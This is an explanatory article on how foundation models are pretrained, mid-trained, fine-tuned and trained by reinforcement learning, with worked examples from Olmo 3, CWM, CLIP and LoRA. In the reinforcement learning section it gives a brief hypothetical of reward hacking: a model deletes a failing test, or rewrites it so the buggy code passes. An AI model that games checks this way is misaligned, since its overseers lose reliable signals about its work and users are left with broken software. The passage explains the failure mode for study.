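# Foundation models, their adaptation to tasks, and reinforcement learning as a route to AGI

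## What a foundation model is and how its training stages fit together

A foundation model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that developers train once on a very large and varied body of data and then adapt to many different tasks. Large language models such as GPT-5 and Claude, which produce text and computer code, are the best-known examples. Since about 2024 developers have done more and more of the adapting by reinforcement learning: the model attempts a task, a scoring rule marks the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this combination leads to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which here means AI that matches capable humans across most cognitive tasks. (Stricter and looser definitions exist, and some of the disagreement comes from that.)

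### From one model per task to one model for many

For most of the history of machine learning, each task had its own model. To sort film reviews into positive and negative, a team would collect reviews, pay people to label them, and train a model on the labelled set. The model could do only that task, so a team that wanted translation had to start again with new data and labels. Until about 2010, experts also had to write rules by hand to turn raw text or pixels into features that a learning algorithm could use. Deep learning, which trains networks of many layers directly on the raw input, removed most of that work, but teams still had to pay for labels.

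Self-supervised learning trains a model without human-written labels. For example, developers can hide a word in a sentence from the web ("I like ___ sprouts") and train the model to fill the gap. The hidden word is the correct answer, so any page of text can become training material. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) coined the term "foundation model" for any model that developers train on broad data, generally by self-supervision at scale, and can then adapt to a wide range of "downstream" tasks, meaning the tasks people want done. Its examples were BERT and GPT-3, which work on text, and CLIP, which links text to images. Stanford CRFM's *Reflections on Foundation Models* (2021), the same group's reply to commentators two months later, kept the definition almost word for word.

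Bommasani and colleagues considered "language model" too narrow a name, since the approach also covers images, speech and protein sequences. "General-purpose model" hid the fact that such a model is unfinished, whereas "foundation" conveys that it is something to build on. The word also implies a risk, because a flaw in a foundation affects everything built on it, and by 2021 nearly all the leading language systems were adaptations of a handful of models. Bommasani and colleagues added that they could not tell whether this foundation was trustworthy.

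They were also struck by the effects of scale. GPT-3 was more than a hundred times the size of its predecessor, GPT-2, and could take on a new task from a description in its prompt. This ability is called in-context learning, and GPT-3's developers had neither trained the model for it nor expected it.

### Weights, tokens, loss and gradient descent

A foundation model is a neural network made of layers of simple units, loosely modelled on neurons, that pass numbers from one layer to the next. Each connection between units has a *weight*, a number that sets the connection's strength. Training changes only the weights, so they contain everything the model has learned. Most of the figures below come from two openly documented models, Olmo 3 from the Allen Institute for AI and Code World Model (CWM) from Meta. Each has a version with 32 billion weights.

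Before the model processes text, software splits it into *tokens*, which are usually words or parts of words. CWM has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. Given some text, the model assigns each token a probability of coming next. To write, the system picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again.

The *loss* measures how wrong a prediction was. For a single token it is

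$$L = -\ln p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that really came next. If the model gave that token 90 percent, the loss is about 0.1. If it gave it 1 percent, the loss is about 4.6.

*Gradient descent* is the procedure that lowers the loss. For each weight $w$, the training software works out how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly, and then moves the weight a small step the other way:

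$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of the step. In practice, developers use refinements of this rule and average the loss over a large batch of text before each step. CWM's first training stage used batches of 8.4 million tokens, so training on 8 trillion tokens took about 950,000 steps.

### One bug through four stages

Suppose a function in an online shop's program should subtract a discount from a price, but a programmer typed a plus sign instead of a minus. A customer with 20 off a price of 100 pays 120. The program's automated test checks for 80, so it fails. A current model can find and fix a bug like this if someone describes the complaint to it. Each of the four training stages contributes to that repair.

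The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by over a hundred independent experts, points out that the big companies publish little about how they train their models. This section therefore relies on open models. For *Olmo 3*, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) released the data, code and intermediate model versions for every training stage. *CWM* (2025) describes a model that Meta built specifically for programming. Both models are small next to the leading commercial systems, whose training stages may differ in proportion.

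**Pretraining** trains the model on large amounts of text, using the next-token loss just described. The 32-billion-weight Olmo 3 processed 5.5 trillion tokens in about 45 days, first on 512 specialised chips and then on 1,024. CWM processed 8 trillion tokens, about 30 percent of them code. After training on that much code, a model will give the minus sign a high probability and the plus sign a low one in a function whose name and arguments are about discounts. In that sense, the model already has the knowledge needed for the repair after pretraining.

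The result is a *base model*, which is awkward to use because it continues whatever text it is given. Given the customer's complaint, it may well produce three more in the same style, since pages of complaints usually continue that way. PyTorch's *A Primer on LLM Post-Training* (2025), a tutorial for engineers, compares a model at this stage to an autocomplete box that does not stop when it should.

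**Mid-training** keeps the same training signal but changes the data. *ReMiT* (2026) describes a shift from general web text to a higher-quality mixture rich in code, science and worked-out reasoning, while the learning rate falls to nearly zero so that the model can consolidate what it has learned. For CWM, Meta's researchers made a large part of this data themselves. They planted bugs in working programs, sometimes by swapping an operator, which is the shop's problem, and checked that a test now failed. They then had an existing language model try to fix the bugs and recorded every command it gave and every response from the computer. The resulting 3 million recorded sessions included somewhat more real bugs, taken from the code-hosting site GitHub, than planted ones.

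The researchers kept the sessions in which the repair failed. At this stage they wanted the model to learn what happens when one edits a file or runs a test, and failed repairs show that as well as successful ones do. They also trained the model on records of program runs that list the value of each variable line by line. This training gives the model some basis for predicting that the faulty function will return 120. The resulting model still predicts text, but it has had far more practice with the kind of text that makes up a repair.

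Mid-training has no agreed definition. According to *OctoThinker* (2025), the term reportedly first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) defines it as any phase between pretraining and post-training that uses less data than the former and more than the latter. *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) stresses that the model should gain particular skills without losing its general ones. For that reason, Meta's CWM team used 30 percent of its mid-training data to repeat pretraining material. The amount of data varies enormously. A mid-training run for Olmo 3 used 100 billion tokens, under 2 percent of its pretraining total, while CWM's used 5 trillion, more than half of its pretraining total.

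**Supervised fine-tuning.** This stage and the ones after it are called *post-training*. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example requests, each paired with the answer the developers want. For the shop, the request would be the complaint together with the program. The answer would show someone finding the function, changing the plus to a minus, running the test again and reporting the result. The signal is again the next-token loss, but the training software counts it only over the answer's tokens, because the model should learn to answer complaints rather than write them. The resulting model responds to requests in the way the examples show.

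SFT uses much less data than pretraining, usually a few billion tokens according to PyTorch. CWM's SFT used far more, 100 billion tokens, though about 30 percent of that repeated mid-training material.

**Reinforcement learning.** What goes in now is the task alone, with some means of scoring the result. There is no model answer. In the case of the shop, the model receives the complaint and a copy of the faulty program, and it can open files, edit them and run commands. When it stops, a script runs the test. The field has its own words for the parts of this arrangement:

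- The *policy* is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here it is the language model itself.
- An *action* is one choice by the policy, such as the next token, or on a coarser view the next command.
- The *environment* is the setting in which the actions have effects: the copy of the program, the tools and the scoring rule.
- A *rollout* is one complete attempt, from the complaint to the last edit.
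- The *reward* is the number that scores the attempt, for instance 1 if the test passes and 0 if it fails.

Say the model makes eight rollouts on the shop's bug and three pass. The training software then adjusts the weights to make the tokens in those three more probable and the tokens in the other five less probable. Repeating this over many tasks produces a model that succeeds more often, and it may use methods that were not in any demonstration. CWM went through this stage on programming contests, mathematics questions and software repair.

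Pipelines differ in the details. Olmo 3 also trained on pairs of better and worse answers, between SFT and reinforcement learning. Many chatbots also go through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), where the reward comes from people's comparisons of answers. Meta's team was not building a general chatbot, so it left out RLHF.

### Imitation and trial

Pretraining, mid-training and SFT are all forms of imitation. The right answer for every token is the one in the data, and training makes the model more likely to produce it. Reinforcement learning only needs a way to tell good results from bad ones.

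PyTorch uses chess to explain the difference between SFT and reinforcement learning. SFT on the games of Magnus Carlsen, the former world champion, would train a model to copy his moves one at a time, so it could not become better than him. With reinforcement learning, the model plays whole games and collects a reward when it wins. It starts out much weaker, but the method doesn't limit it to Carlsen's level. In practice, the distinction is less sharp. Developers often have a model write many answers to the same request, keep the best, and use those for SFT, so the model learns to imitate its own successes. Earlier versions of CWM generated some of its SFT data this way.

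Reinforcement learning has a higher ceiling than SFT, but it gives the model much less feedback. A repair session can run to thousands of tokens. SFT corrects the model on each token, whereas reinforcement learning may give the whole session a single score. The model also has to generate every attempt before it can be scored, which takes time and computing power.

Reinforcement learning also requires a model that already succeeds some of the time, which is why it comes after the other stages. If all eight rollouts on the shop's bug fail, they all earn a reward of zero, and there is no success to make more probable. A network with random weights would never hit on a working repair by chance, so the earlier stages have to train the model until it sometimes does.

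Reinforcement learning can also fail in its own way, through *reward hacking*, where a model gets a high score in a way the designers did not intend. For example, a model that deletes the shop's failing test, or rewrites it to expect 120, may earn the full reward while customers keep overpaying. The quality of the scoring limits what reinforcement learning can achieve, much as the quality of the examples limits SFT.

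### From last step to main effort

For several years, reinforcement learning was a small final training step, used mostly to make a chatbot's answers more agreeable. Progress came mainly from larger models and more pretraining data. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that since January 2025, gains have come increasingly from post-training and from letting models compute for longer when they answer.

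Olmo 3's initial training followed the older pattern of spending much more time on pretraining than on post-training, but later work increased the share of reinforcement learning. Pretraining, mid-training and a short extra stage for long documents took about 47 days. All of post-training took about 9 days, including roughly 5 for the final reinforcement learning runs. After the release, Ettinger and colleagues continued their best reinforcement learning run for another 21 days, producing Olmo 3.1 Think, which became their strongest model. Those 21 days used 224 chips, compared with as many as 1,024 for pretraining, so the additional run's share of the computing power was smaller than its share of the training time.

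A more striking figure comes from Scale AI, which supplies training data to Google DeepMind, Meta and Apple, among others. Chetan Rane, who runs its products for agents and reinforcement learning environments, told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz in February 2026 that reinforcement learning made up more than half of the company's training work, up from "probably less than a quarter" six months earlier (Kantrowitz, 2026, *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*). This is decent evidence of what AI companies were newly willing to pay for, but it doesn't show how they divide their computing power. The figure is self-reported and covers only Scale's projects, so it leaves out most of what goes into pretraining, where the text comes largely from the web.

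Rane also told Kantrowitz that skills trained this way carry over to new situations only to some extent, and that there are "fundamental limitations". Scale has a financial interest in this claim too, because its customers have to buy more environments when skills carry over less.

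## Pretraining on unlabelled text and images

Most of the early successes that reinforcement learning builds on come from pretraining. For text, the training signal comes from the words themselves, and for images it can come from captions.

### Predicting the next token

For a text of $T$ tokens, $x_1$ to $x_T$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Each term is the single-token loss $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a token based on all the tokens before it. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the total is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gives the whole text. Lowering the loss therefore makes the training text more probable under the model.

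Take the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra", and treat each city name as one token. Early in training, the model might give "Sydney" a probability of 0.5 and "Canberra" 0.25. The loss on that token is $-\ln 0.25 = 1.39$ nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The network arrives at these probabilities by computing a score $z$ for every token in its vocabulary and converting the scores:

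$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With this formula, the slope of the loss with respect to a token's score is $p - 1$ for the correct token and $p$ for every other token, which gives −0.75 for "Canberra" and +0.5 for "Sydney". Gradient descent therefore raises the score of "Canberra" and lowers that of "Sydney". It lowers the scores of improbable wrong tokens less. Once the probability of "Canberra" has risen from 0.25 to 0.5, the loss is 0.69 nats. A single update changes the probability much less than this, because the same weights are also used to predict the millions of other tokens in the batch.

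The model makes a prediction at every position, so a page of 1,000 tokens supplies 1,000 small exercises with their answers.

### Filling gaps instead

GPT models read from left to right, as in the formula above. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) at Google instead trained a model to recover a random 15 percent of the tokens from the words on both sides. The model cannot predict every token this way, because a network that sees both sides of each word can indirectly see the word itself and copy it. Blanks also never occur in real use, so the researchers replaced only 80 percent of the chosen tokens with a blank, replaced another 10 percent with a random token, and left the rest unchanged.

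Using the words on both sides of a missing word helped with understanding text. The smaller version of BERT was the same size as OpenAI's first GPT and had nearly the same design apart from the reading direction. It averaged 79.6 on a set of language tests called GLUE, against GPT's 75.1. Reading direction may not account for the whole difference, since BERT also trained on Wikipedia and on a second exercise, judging whether one sentence really followed another.

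GPT's next-token prediction had two advantages that mattered more later. It gets a training signal from every token, while BERT gets one from about one in seven, and it can generate text. BERT needed a new output layer and labelled examples for each task, whereas a next-token model can produce a translation, an answer or a program by continuing a text.

### Matching pictures to captions

Photos on the web often have captions that people wrote for readers, not for training models. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) introduced CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on 400 million image-caption pairs. One of CLIP's two networks turns an image into a list of numbers, called an *embedding*, and the other does the same for a caption. Training with a *contrastive loss* makes the two embeddings similar if the image and caption belong together and dissimilar if they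 don't.

Suppose a batch contains three pairs. The software compares every image with every caption and gets nine scores:

| | "a dog on a beach" | "a red bicycle" | "a bowl of soup" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the dog | **3** | 1 | 0 |
| Photo of the bicycle | 1 | **2** | 1 |
| Photo of the soup | 0 | 2 | **2** |

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of image $i$ with caption $j$. The loss for image $i$ is

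$$L_i = -\ln \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_j e^{s_{ij}}}$$

This is the next-token loss, except that the probabilities are over the captions in the batch instead of the tokens in the vocabulary. The model assigns the dog photo's caption a probability of 0.84, for a loss of 0.17. The bicycle photo's caption gets 0.58, for a loss of 0.55. The soup photo fits two captions equally well, so its own caption gets 0.47, for a loss of 0.76. The average loss is 0.49.

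The software then does the same down the columns, matching each caption to a photo. Those losses are 0.17, 0.86 and 0.41, averaging 0.48. The loss for the batch is the mean of the row and column averages, about 0.49, whereas pure guessing would give a loss of $\ln 3$, or 1.10. The next update will mostly reduce the similarity between the soup photo and the bicycle caption.

CLIP's batches held 32,768 image-caption pairs. A batch that size will include more than one photo of soup, so the embeddings have to capture which soup each photo shows. OpenAI's researchers also tried training a model to predict the caption's words, but matching images to captions was more efficient. Many captions would suit any one photo, so a model trained to predict the exact wording uses much of its training on details that the photo doesn't determine.

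CLIP can score how well a caption fits a picture, but it cannot write one. Writing a caption requires giving a language model access to the picture.

### How a language model reads a picture

Google's Gemma 3 turns images into tokens in the usual way, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the figures. The software cuts an image of 896 by 896 pixels into 4,096 patches of 14 by 14 pixels. A vision encoder with about 417 million weights turns each patch into an embedding. The software then averages neighbouring embeddings, which leaves 256, each covering a square of 56 by 56 pixels. A small final layer converts these to the width that the language model uses for words, and they enter the prompt as "visual tokens".

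The encoder in this example is SigLIP, a later relative of CLIP that also learned by matching images with text. The two routes therefore usually work together. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL also combines them. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) explains that the model's encoder trained first on a CLIP-style objective, and that its patch embeddings then sit in the language model's context like those of any other token. Its successor, Qwen3-VL, starts from a newer SigLIP and merges each two-by-two block of patches into one visual token, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

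*More Than Seeing* (2026) points out that the loss in this design usually covers only the text. The model isn't trained to predict the next image patch, so a picture contributes to training only by making the words after it easier to predict.

Some developers instead convert images into discrete tokens. For *Apertus 1.5* (2026), a separate program converts each image into a series of entries from a fixed list, which the developers added to the model's vocabulary. The model can then read and predict image tokens as it does text tokens. However, from the second training stage onward, the Apertus team counted the loss only on text.

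Most current models still use a pretrained encoder, according to Brown, Hoang and colleagues (2026) in *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding*. Four of the five models in the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) have one, and its weights stay frozen during pretraining. The fifth, with 12 billion weights, has no encoder and instead uses a single layer of 35 million weights to turn raw patches of 48 by 48 pixels into embeddings. Qwen3.5 and Kimi K3 also introduced images earlier, mixing them with text from the start of pretraining, as *Can Discrete Tokens Serve as Semantically Lossless Representations of Visual Signals?* (2026) notes. Kimi K3's encoder was trained from scratch alongside the language model.

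Published models differ in so many ways that it is hard to tell which design is best by comparing them. Brown and colleagues therefore trained all their models from scratch on the same data and with the same total amount of computation, including any used to pretrain the image encoder. An encoder trained together with the language model did as well as a pretrained one. Removing the encoder hurt visual question answering, especially on charts and text within images, and adding the same number of weights to the language model did not make up for it. Training on text alone first and adding images later also lowered the visual scores.

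So CLIP-style pretraining looks optional, while weights reserved for vision look useful. *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026) also found that giving text and vision their own layers inside the model improved results on both. But the language models in Brown and colleagues' study had at most 6.4 billion weights, and the 12-billion-weight Gemma does respectably without an encoder. It scored 88.4 on a test of questions about infographics, against 89.3 for a 26-billion-weight model in the same family that has one. The family has no 12-billion-weight version with an encoder, so it's hard to tell how much dropping the encoder affected performance.

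### Skills that nobody labelled

Suppose a proof in the training data contains "$n = 2k$, so $n^2 =$" followed by "$4k^2$". A model that has learned only which expressions are common in proofs might spread its probability evenly over ten of them, for a loss of 2.30 nats. If its weights can carry out the squaring, it might give the right expression 95 percent, for a loss of 0.05 nats. The letters and numbers vary from proof to proof, so memorising old proofs helps little with new ones. Weights that do algebra have a lower loss, so gradient descent can arrive at them without any explicit instruction to learn algebra.

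Predicting the next line of a program is easier for a model that keeps track of which variables exist, what values they hold and what the function is for. CLIP picked up some ability to read text in images, presumably because captions often repeat the words on a sign or book cover in the photo.

Pretraining can produce a skill in this way, but it isn't guaranteed to. If a shallow pattern predicts the text just as well, the loss is just as low, and the model may learn that pattern instead. Most tokens in ordinary prose can be predicted without a proof or a calculation, so only a small part of the data pushes the model to learn such things. Yann Dubois, who co-leads a post-training team at OpenAI, said in a 2026 podcast interview (available as The Transcript Desk's *OpenAI's Yann Dubois*) that current models seem to understand gravity without having seen anything fall, but still lack some common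 sense.

### What people write and what is true

The next-token loss rewards a model for matching the text, whether or not the text is true. For example, ten web pages might contain a sentence that begins "From the Moon, the Great Wall of China is". Seven continue with "visible", which is false, and three with "invisible". If nothing earlier on the pages tells them apart, the lowest possible average loss is 0.61 nats, which a model reaches by giving "visible" a probability of 0.7. A model that gave "invisible" a probability of 0.95 would have an average loss of 2.11 nats, so pretraining would push it back towards the false answer.

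The earlier text on a page often indicates what kind of source it is. A model can learn that encyclopedias and joke sites continue the same sentence differently, so it may well have learned the correct fact even when its default continuation is wrong. Later training can help the model use that fact reliably.

Missing results are a harder problem. Someone on a forum may suggest a fix for a program without anyone reporting whether it worked, and a published proof may leave out the approaches that failed. A model trained on such pages learns what a suggestion or a finished proof looks like, but gets little information about which actions succeed. One way to supply that information is to train on recorded repair sessions that include failed attempts and test results, as Meta did for CWM.

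### How much text is left

Larger models need more text, and the supply of human-written text is limited. Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2022) give the best-known estimate of that supply in *Will we run out of data?*, which they updated in 2024. They put the text on the indexed web at about 510 trillion tokens, with a range of 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. After removing duplicates, they estimate that only 10 to 40 percent of it is good enough to train on without much loss of performance. But a model can train on the same text more than once, which they treat as multiplying the supply by up to five. These adjustments leave an effective stock of roughly 400 trillion tokens.

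The largest training sets in 2024 had around 10 trillion tokens, and their size had been growing by a factor of 2.4 each year. At that rate, they would reach 400 trillion tokens in a little over four years, which gives the median forecast of 2028. The full range is 2026 to 2032.

Openly documented models still train on far less text than is available. Trinity Large, one of the bigger ones, trained on 17 trillion tokens, according to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026). But developers run short of good text much earlier, and *BeyondWeb* (2025) uses the term "data wall" for the point at which information-dense text becomes too scarce. Web data is also falling further behind computing power. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) cites estimates that web data grows by 3 percent a year while the computing power for pretraining quadruples.

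The simplest response is to train on the same text more than once. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) summarises work from 2023 which found that up to four passes are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains shrink quickly. Researchers have also returned to older methods for small datasets, as *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) describes. One is to penalise large weights, which makes it harder for a model to memorise its data. Another is to train several models and average their predictions. *Pre-training under infinite compute* estimates that combining such methods could match the standard recipe with about a fifth of the data. Its experiments used 200 million tokens, however, so the saving may not carry over to commercial runs, which use trillions.

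The response that developers have taken furthest is *synthetic data*, which is text written by a model. Much of it is rephrased web text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes one method, in which a language model rewrites each document several times as an encyclopedia article, with random variation, and the rewrites are mixed with the originals in a chosen proportion. The originals average 1,243 tokens and the rewrites 708. Rewriting probably adds few new facts, but it gives the next model the same content in cleaner and more varied forms.

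Synthetic data is now a major part of pretraining. DatologyAI, the company that prepared the data for the Trinity models, generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens, about 6.5 trillion of them by rephrasing web pages. The total is more than all the text used to pretrain Olmo 3. *BeyondWeb* reports that OpenAI highlighted synthetic data as a key innovation in developing GPT-5, but that researchers do not thoroughly understand when and why it works.

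Around 2024, Dubois thought that pretraining was starting to hit a wall. By 2026 he believed that the field had not quite reached the data wall, because companies had found ways around the shortage. He would not discuss OpenAI's pretraining, but as indirect evidence he pointed to Anthropic's prices, which he took as a sign that its models had become much larger and were still improving. His view is compatible with the forecast by Villalobos and colleagues, whose median date is still two years away.

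Images and video could add a large amount of training data, but so far they have done less for general ability than text has. Villalobos and colleagues estimate the web's images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion, more than twice the indexed text. Models with a text-only loss get no direct signal from the pictures, so a video without useful accompanying text gives them almost nothing to predict. Dubois had long expected large amounts of multimodal data to improve reasoning. He still thinks it would help, particularly for robots, but he told his interviewer that Anthropic's models had made him less sure it was necessary, since they are very capable without being the strongest at handling images.

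## Adaptation by prompting and supervised fine-tuning

Pretraining gives a model many skills, and adaptation gets it to use the right one for a particular task. Adaptation methods differ mainly in how many of the model's weights they change, from none in prompting to all in full fine-tuning.

### Examples in the prompt

Suppose the online shop wants to sort its customers' emails into "billing", "delivery" and "other". A prompt could contain a few old emails, each followed by its category, and then a new email without one. A next-token model will probably continue the pattern by supplying a category. The examples affect the prediction only by changing the text it depends on, and the model's weights stay the same.

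Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this in-context learning in GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction, a one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit into GPT-3's limit of 2,048 tokens, usually between 10 and 100. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3 percent zero-shot, 68.0 percent one-shot and 71.2 percent few-shot. The few-shot score was a record at the time, even against models fine-tuned to answer such questions from memory.

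The researchers also trained seven smaller models, the smallest with 125 million weights. Larger models often gained more from the examples. Few-shot GPT-3 still did poorly on some tests, including ANLI, where a model has to judge whether one statement follows from another.

"Learning" may not be the right word for this. The task may have appeared many times in the pretraining data, in which case the examples only show the model which task to do. Brown and colleagues left the question open, though they tested GPT-3 on tasks unlikely to be in its training data, such as using an invented word after seeing a single definition, and it could do some of them. Either way, the prompt doesn't change the weights, and researchers disagree about whether very long prompts could make up for that in a system that has to learn as it works.

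### Captions as class names

CLIP, the OpenAI model that matches images with captions, can classify pictures in a similar way. The standard test is ImageNet, which has 1,000 object classes. The software writes a caption for each class, such as "A photo of a beagle", and turns all the captions into embeddings. It then picks the caption whose embedding is most similar to the photo's.

*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* reports 76.2 percent accuracy for this method. That matched the original ResNet-50, a well-known image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled photos, none of which CLIP used. The best earlier attempt without ImageNet labels, from 2017, reached 11.5 percent, though with much less data and computing power.

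The wording of the captions matters, as it does for GPT-3's prompts. A bare class name can be ambiguous, since ImageNet has one class for the bird called a crane and another for the machine, and captions on the web are rarely a single word. Putting the name into "A photo of a ..." raised accuracy on ImageNet by 1.3 percentage points, and averaging the embeddings of 80 different templates added another 3.5. Across 36 datasets, better wording helped on average about as much as quadrupling the computing power.

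CLIP was weak at counting objects, reading traffic signs and spotting tumours in tissue samples, perhaps partly because few web captions describe such things precisely.

### A small classifier on frozen features

Another method adds some new weights and leaves the model's own weights frozen, meaning that gradient descent doesn't change them. The software runs each labelled image through the model and keeps only the embedding $x$. It then trains a single layer that gives each class $i$ a score:

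$$z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$$

The same formula used in next-token prediction converts the scores into probabilities. With ten classes and an embedding of 1,000 numbers, the layer has only 10,010 weights.

CLIP's caption method is a classifier of this form, with each caption's embedding as $w_i$. OpenAI's researchers could therefore compare it with a classifier trained on labelled images, using the same features for both. On average over 20 datasets, the caption classifier did as well as one trained on four labelled images per class. A few photos are a poor way to explain a category, because a photo labelled "boxer" may also show a sofa and a garden, and the label doesn't specify which part of the photo it refers to.

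When trained on all the available labels, the classifier usually outperformed the captions, by 10 to 25 points on most datasets. The number of labelled images per class it needed to match them ranged from less than one to 184. So it makes sense to start with a description, and to collect labels if the task is important enough to justify many of them.

A classifier like this can only use information already in the embedding. If CLIP's embedding of a photo doesn't record how many objects are in it, no layer on top can recover the number. The remaining methods change how the model itself computes.

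### Low-rank adapters

Full fine-tuning continues gradient descent on every weight in the model. For a dataset of requests $x$ and answers $y$, the loss is

$$L = -\sum_{(x,y)} \sum_{t} \ln p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

which is the supervised fine-tuning loss again. The drawback is cost. Each task produces a new copy of the whole model, and for GPT-3 one copy takes up 350 gigabytes. Training needs about 1.2 terabytes of memory, because the software also stores extra numbers for every weight that it updates.

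Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a much cheaper method called low-rank adaptation. It freezes each of the model's weight matrices $W_0$ and trains a correction, which is the product of two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix $W_0$ has 16.8 million weights. For a correction of rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096. Each has 32,768 weights, so training adjusts 65,536 numbers, 0.39 percent as many as $W_0$ contains. The product $BA$ is the same size as $W_0$, so the software can add the two.

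Using fewer numbers limits which matrices $BA$ can be. At rank 1, for example, a column (1, 2, 3) times a row (4, 0, 1) gives a three-by-three matrix with the rows (4, 0, 1), (8, 0, 2) and (12, 0, 3). Six numbers have produced nine, but every row is a multiple of (4, 0, 1). At rank 8, every row is a weighted sum of the same eight rows. Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a pretrained model to a task needs only a simple change of this kind.

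Training starts with $B$ set to zero, so the model at first behaves as before. After training, developers can add the correction to the original weights, so the adapted model runs as fast as the original. They can also store the adapters separately and switch between them. One adapter for GPT-3 took up about 35 megabytes, so storing the model with a hundred adapters takes 354 gigabytes, compared with 35 terabytes for a hundred full copies.

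On a test of turning questions into database queries, full fine-tuning of GPT-3 reached 73.8 percent. LoRA reached 73.4 percent with 4.7 million trained weights and 74.0 percent with 37.7 million. These differences are within the noise. Hu and colleagues did not expect LoRA to match full fine-tuning on every task. They thought retraining the whole model could certainly do better if, for instance, the new task were in a language the model had not trained on.

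### When an adapter is enough

Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) is the most careful comparison of LoRA with full fine-tuning. The start-up sells LoRA fine-tuning as a service, so it gains if adapters work well, but its researchers also looked for where adapters fail. They trained Llama and Qwen models on one instruction-following dataset and one reasoning dataset, using adapters of rank 1 to 512. They tried a range of learning rates for each setting so that a poor choice wouldn't put either method at a disadvantage.

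On small and medium-sized datasets, high-rank adapters learned as quickly as full fine-tuning and ended at about the same loss. Low-rank adapters also kept pace at first but then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks. The researchers attribute this to the adapter running out of capacity to store new information.

Their figures give a rough estimate of that room. Earlier work found that a network can store about 2 bits per weight, and memorising typical training text takes about 1 bit per token. A rank-256 adapter on every layer of an 8-billion-weight Llama model has 700 million weights, enough to memorise around 1.4 billion tokens. A company's few thousand examples are far below this limit, while the 100 billion tokens used in Code World Model's supervised fine-tuning are far above it. This estimate is conservative because a model can learn from examples without memorising them.

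The study corrected the original advice about where to put adapters. Hu and colleagues had adapted only the attention matrices, which move information between tokens. Thinking Machines found that models learned faster with adapters on the layers that process each token separately, which contain most of the weights. This was true even when both approaches trained about the same number of weights. LoRA also needed a learning rate about ten times that of full fine-tuning, and in some settings large batches hurt its performance more.

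LoRA reduces computation as well as memory use. For an $N$ by $N$ weight matrix, full fine-tuning takes $N^2$ multiplications to compute the output, $N^2$ to pass the error back to earlier layers, and $N^2$ to work out how to change the weights. An adapter of rank $r$ replaces the last $N^2$ with $6Nr$, for a total of $2N^2 + 6Nr$. With $N = 4096$ and $r = 8$, this is 67 percent of the multiplications needed for full fine-tuning.

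Even rank-1 adapters matched full fine-tuning in reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. A single score at the end of an attempt carries about one bit of information, so 10,000 problems with 32 attempts each provide at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had about 3 million weights, which is more than enough to store that information.

mlsquare's *Reproducing LoRA without Regret* independently repeated the experiments with a 4-billion-weight Qwen model and also found that LoRA could match full fine-tuning, but it tested this only on small datasets. The claim about larger datasets rests mainly on the company's original experiments.

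### Training a model to follow instructions

The methods so far adapt a model to one task at a time. In instruction tuning, developers fine-tune a model on many tasks at once, each phrased as an instruction, hoping it will also follow instructions for tasks it wasn't trained on.

In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners* (2021), Wei, Bosma and colleagues at Google tested this on a model with 137 billion weights. They wrote ten templates for each of 62 existing datasets. A template for a dataset of film reviews, for example, could turn each review into a question about whether it was positive. Some templates reversed the task, so that the model had to write a review.

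To test whether the skill carried over to new types of task, the researchers grouped the datasets into 12 types and left out one type at a time. Before testing the model on whether one statement follows from another, for example, they removed all datasets of that type from the training, along with the similar paraphrase datasets. The resulting model, FLAN, beat zero-shot GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets despite being smaller. On 10 of them, it beat GPT-3 even when GPT-3 was given examples in the prompt.

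Two further experiments suggest that the instructions themselves were responsible. When the researchers trained the model on the same datasets with only the inputs and outputs, or with just the dataset's name in front, it did much worse on new types of task. Training on more types of task generally improved the results, and the improvement hadn't levelled off at seven types.

FLAN's fine-tuning ran for 30,000 steps of 8,192 tokens, or about 250 million tokens, which is 0.01 percent of the size of the pretraining data. That is probably too little text to teach a model to translate or to answer questions about a passage. More likely, the model could already do much of this, and the tuning made it respond to a plain request. This fits with FLAN improving on only three of seven tasks that amounted to finishing a sentence, which a base model needs no instruction to do.

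Wei and colleagues found that instruction tuning made models of 8 billion weights or fewer worse at new types of task. They suspected that the training tasks used up all of a small model's capacity. The finding is now mainly of historical interest, since developers later tuned much smaller models successfully on other data.

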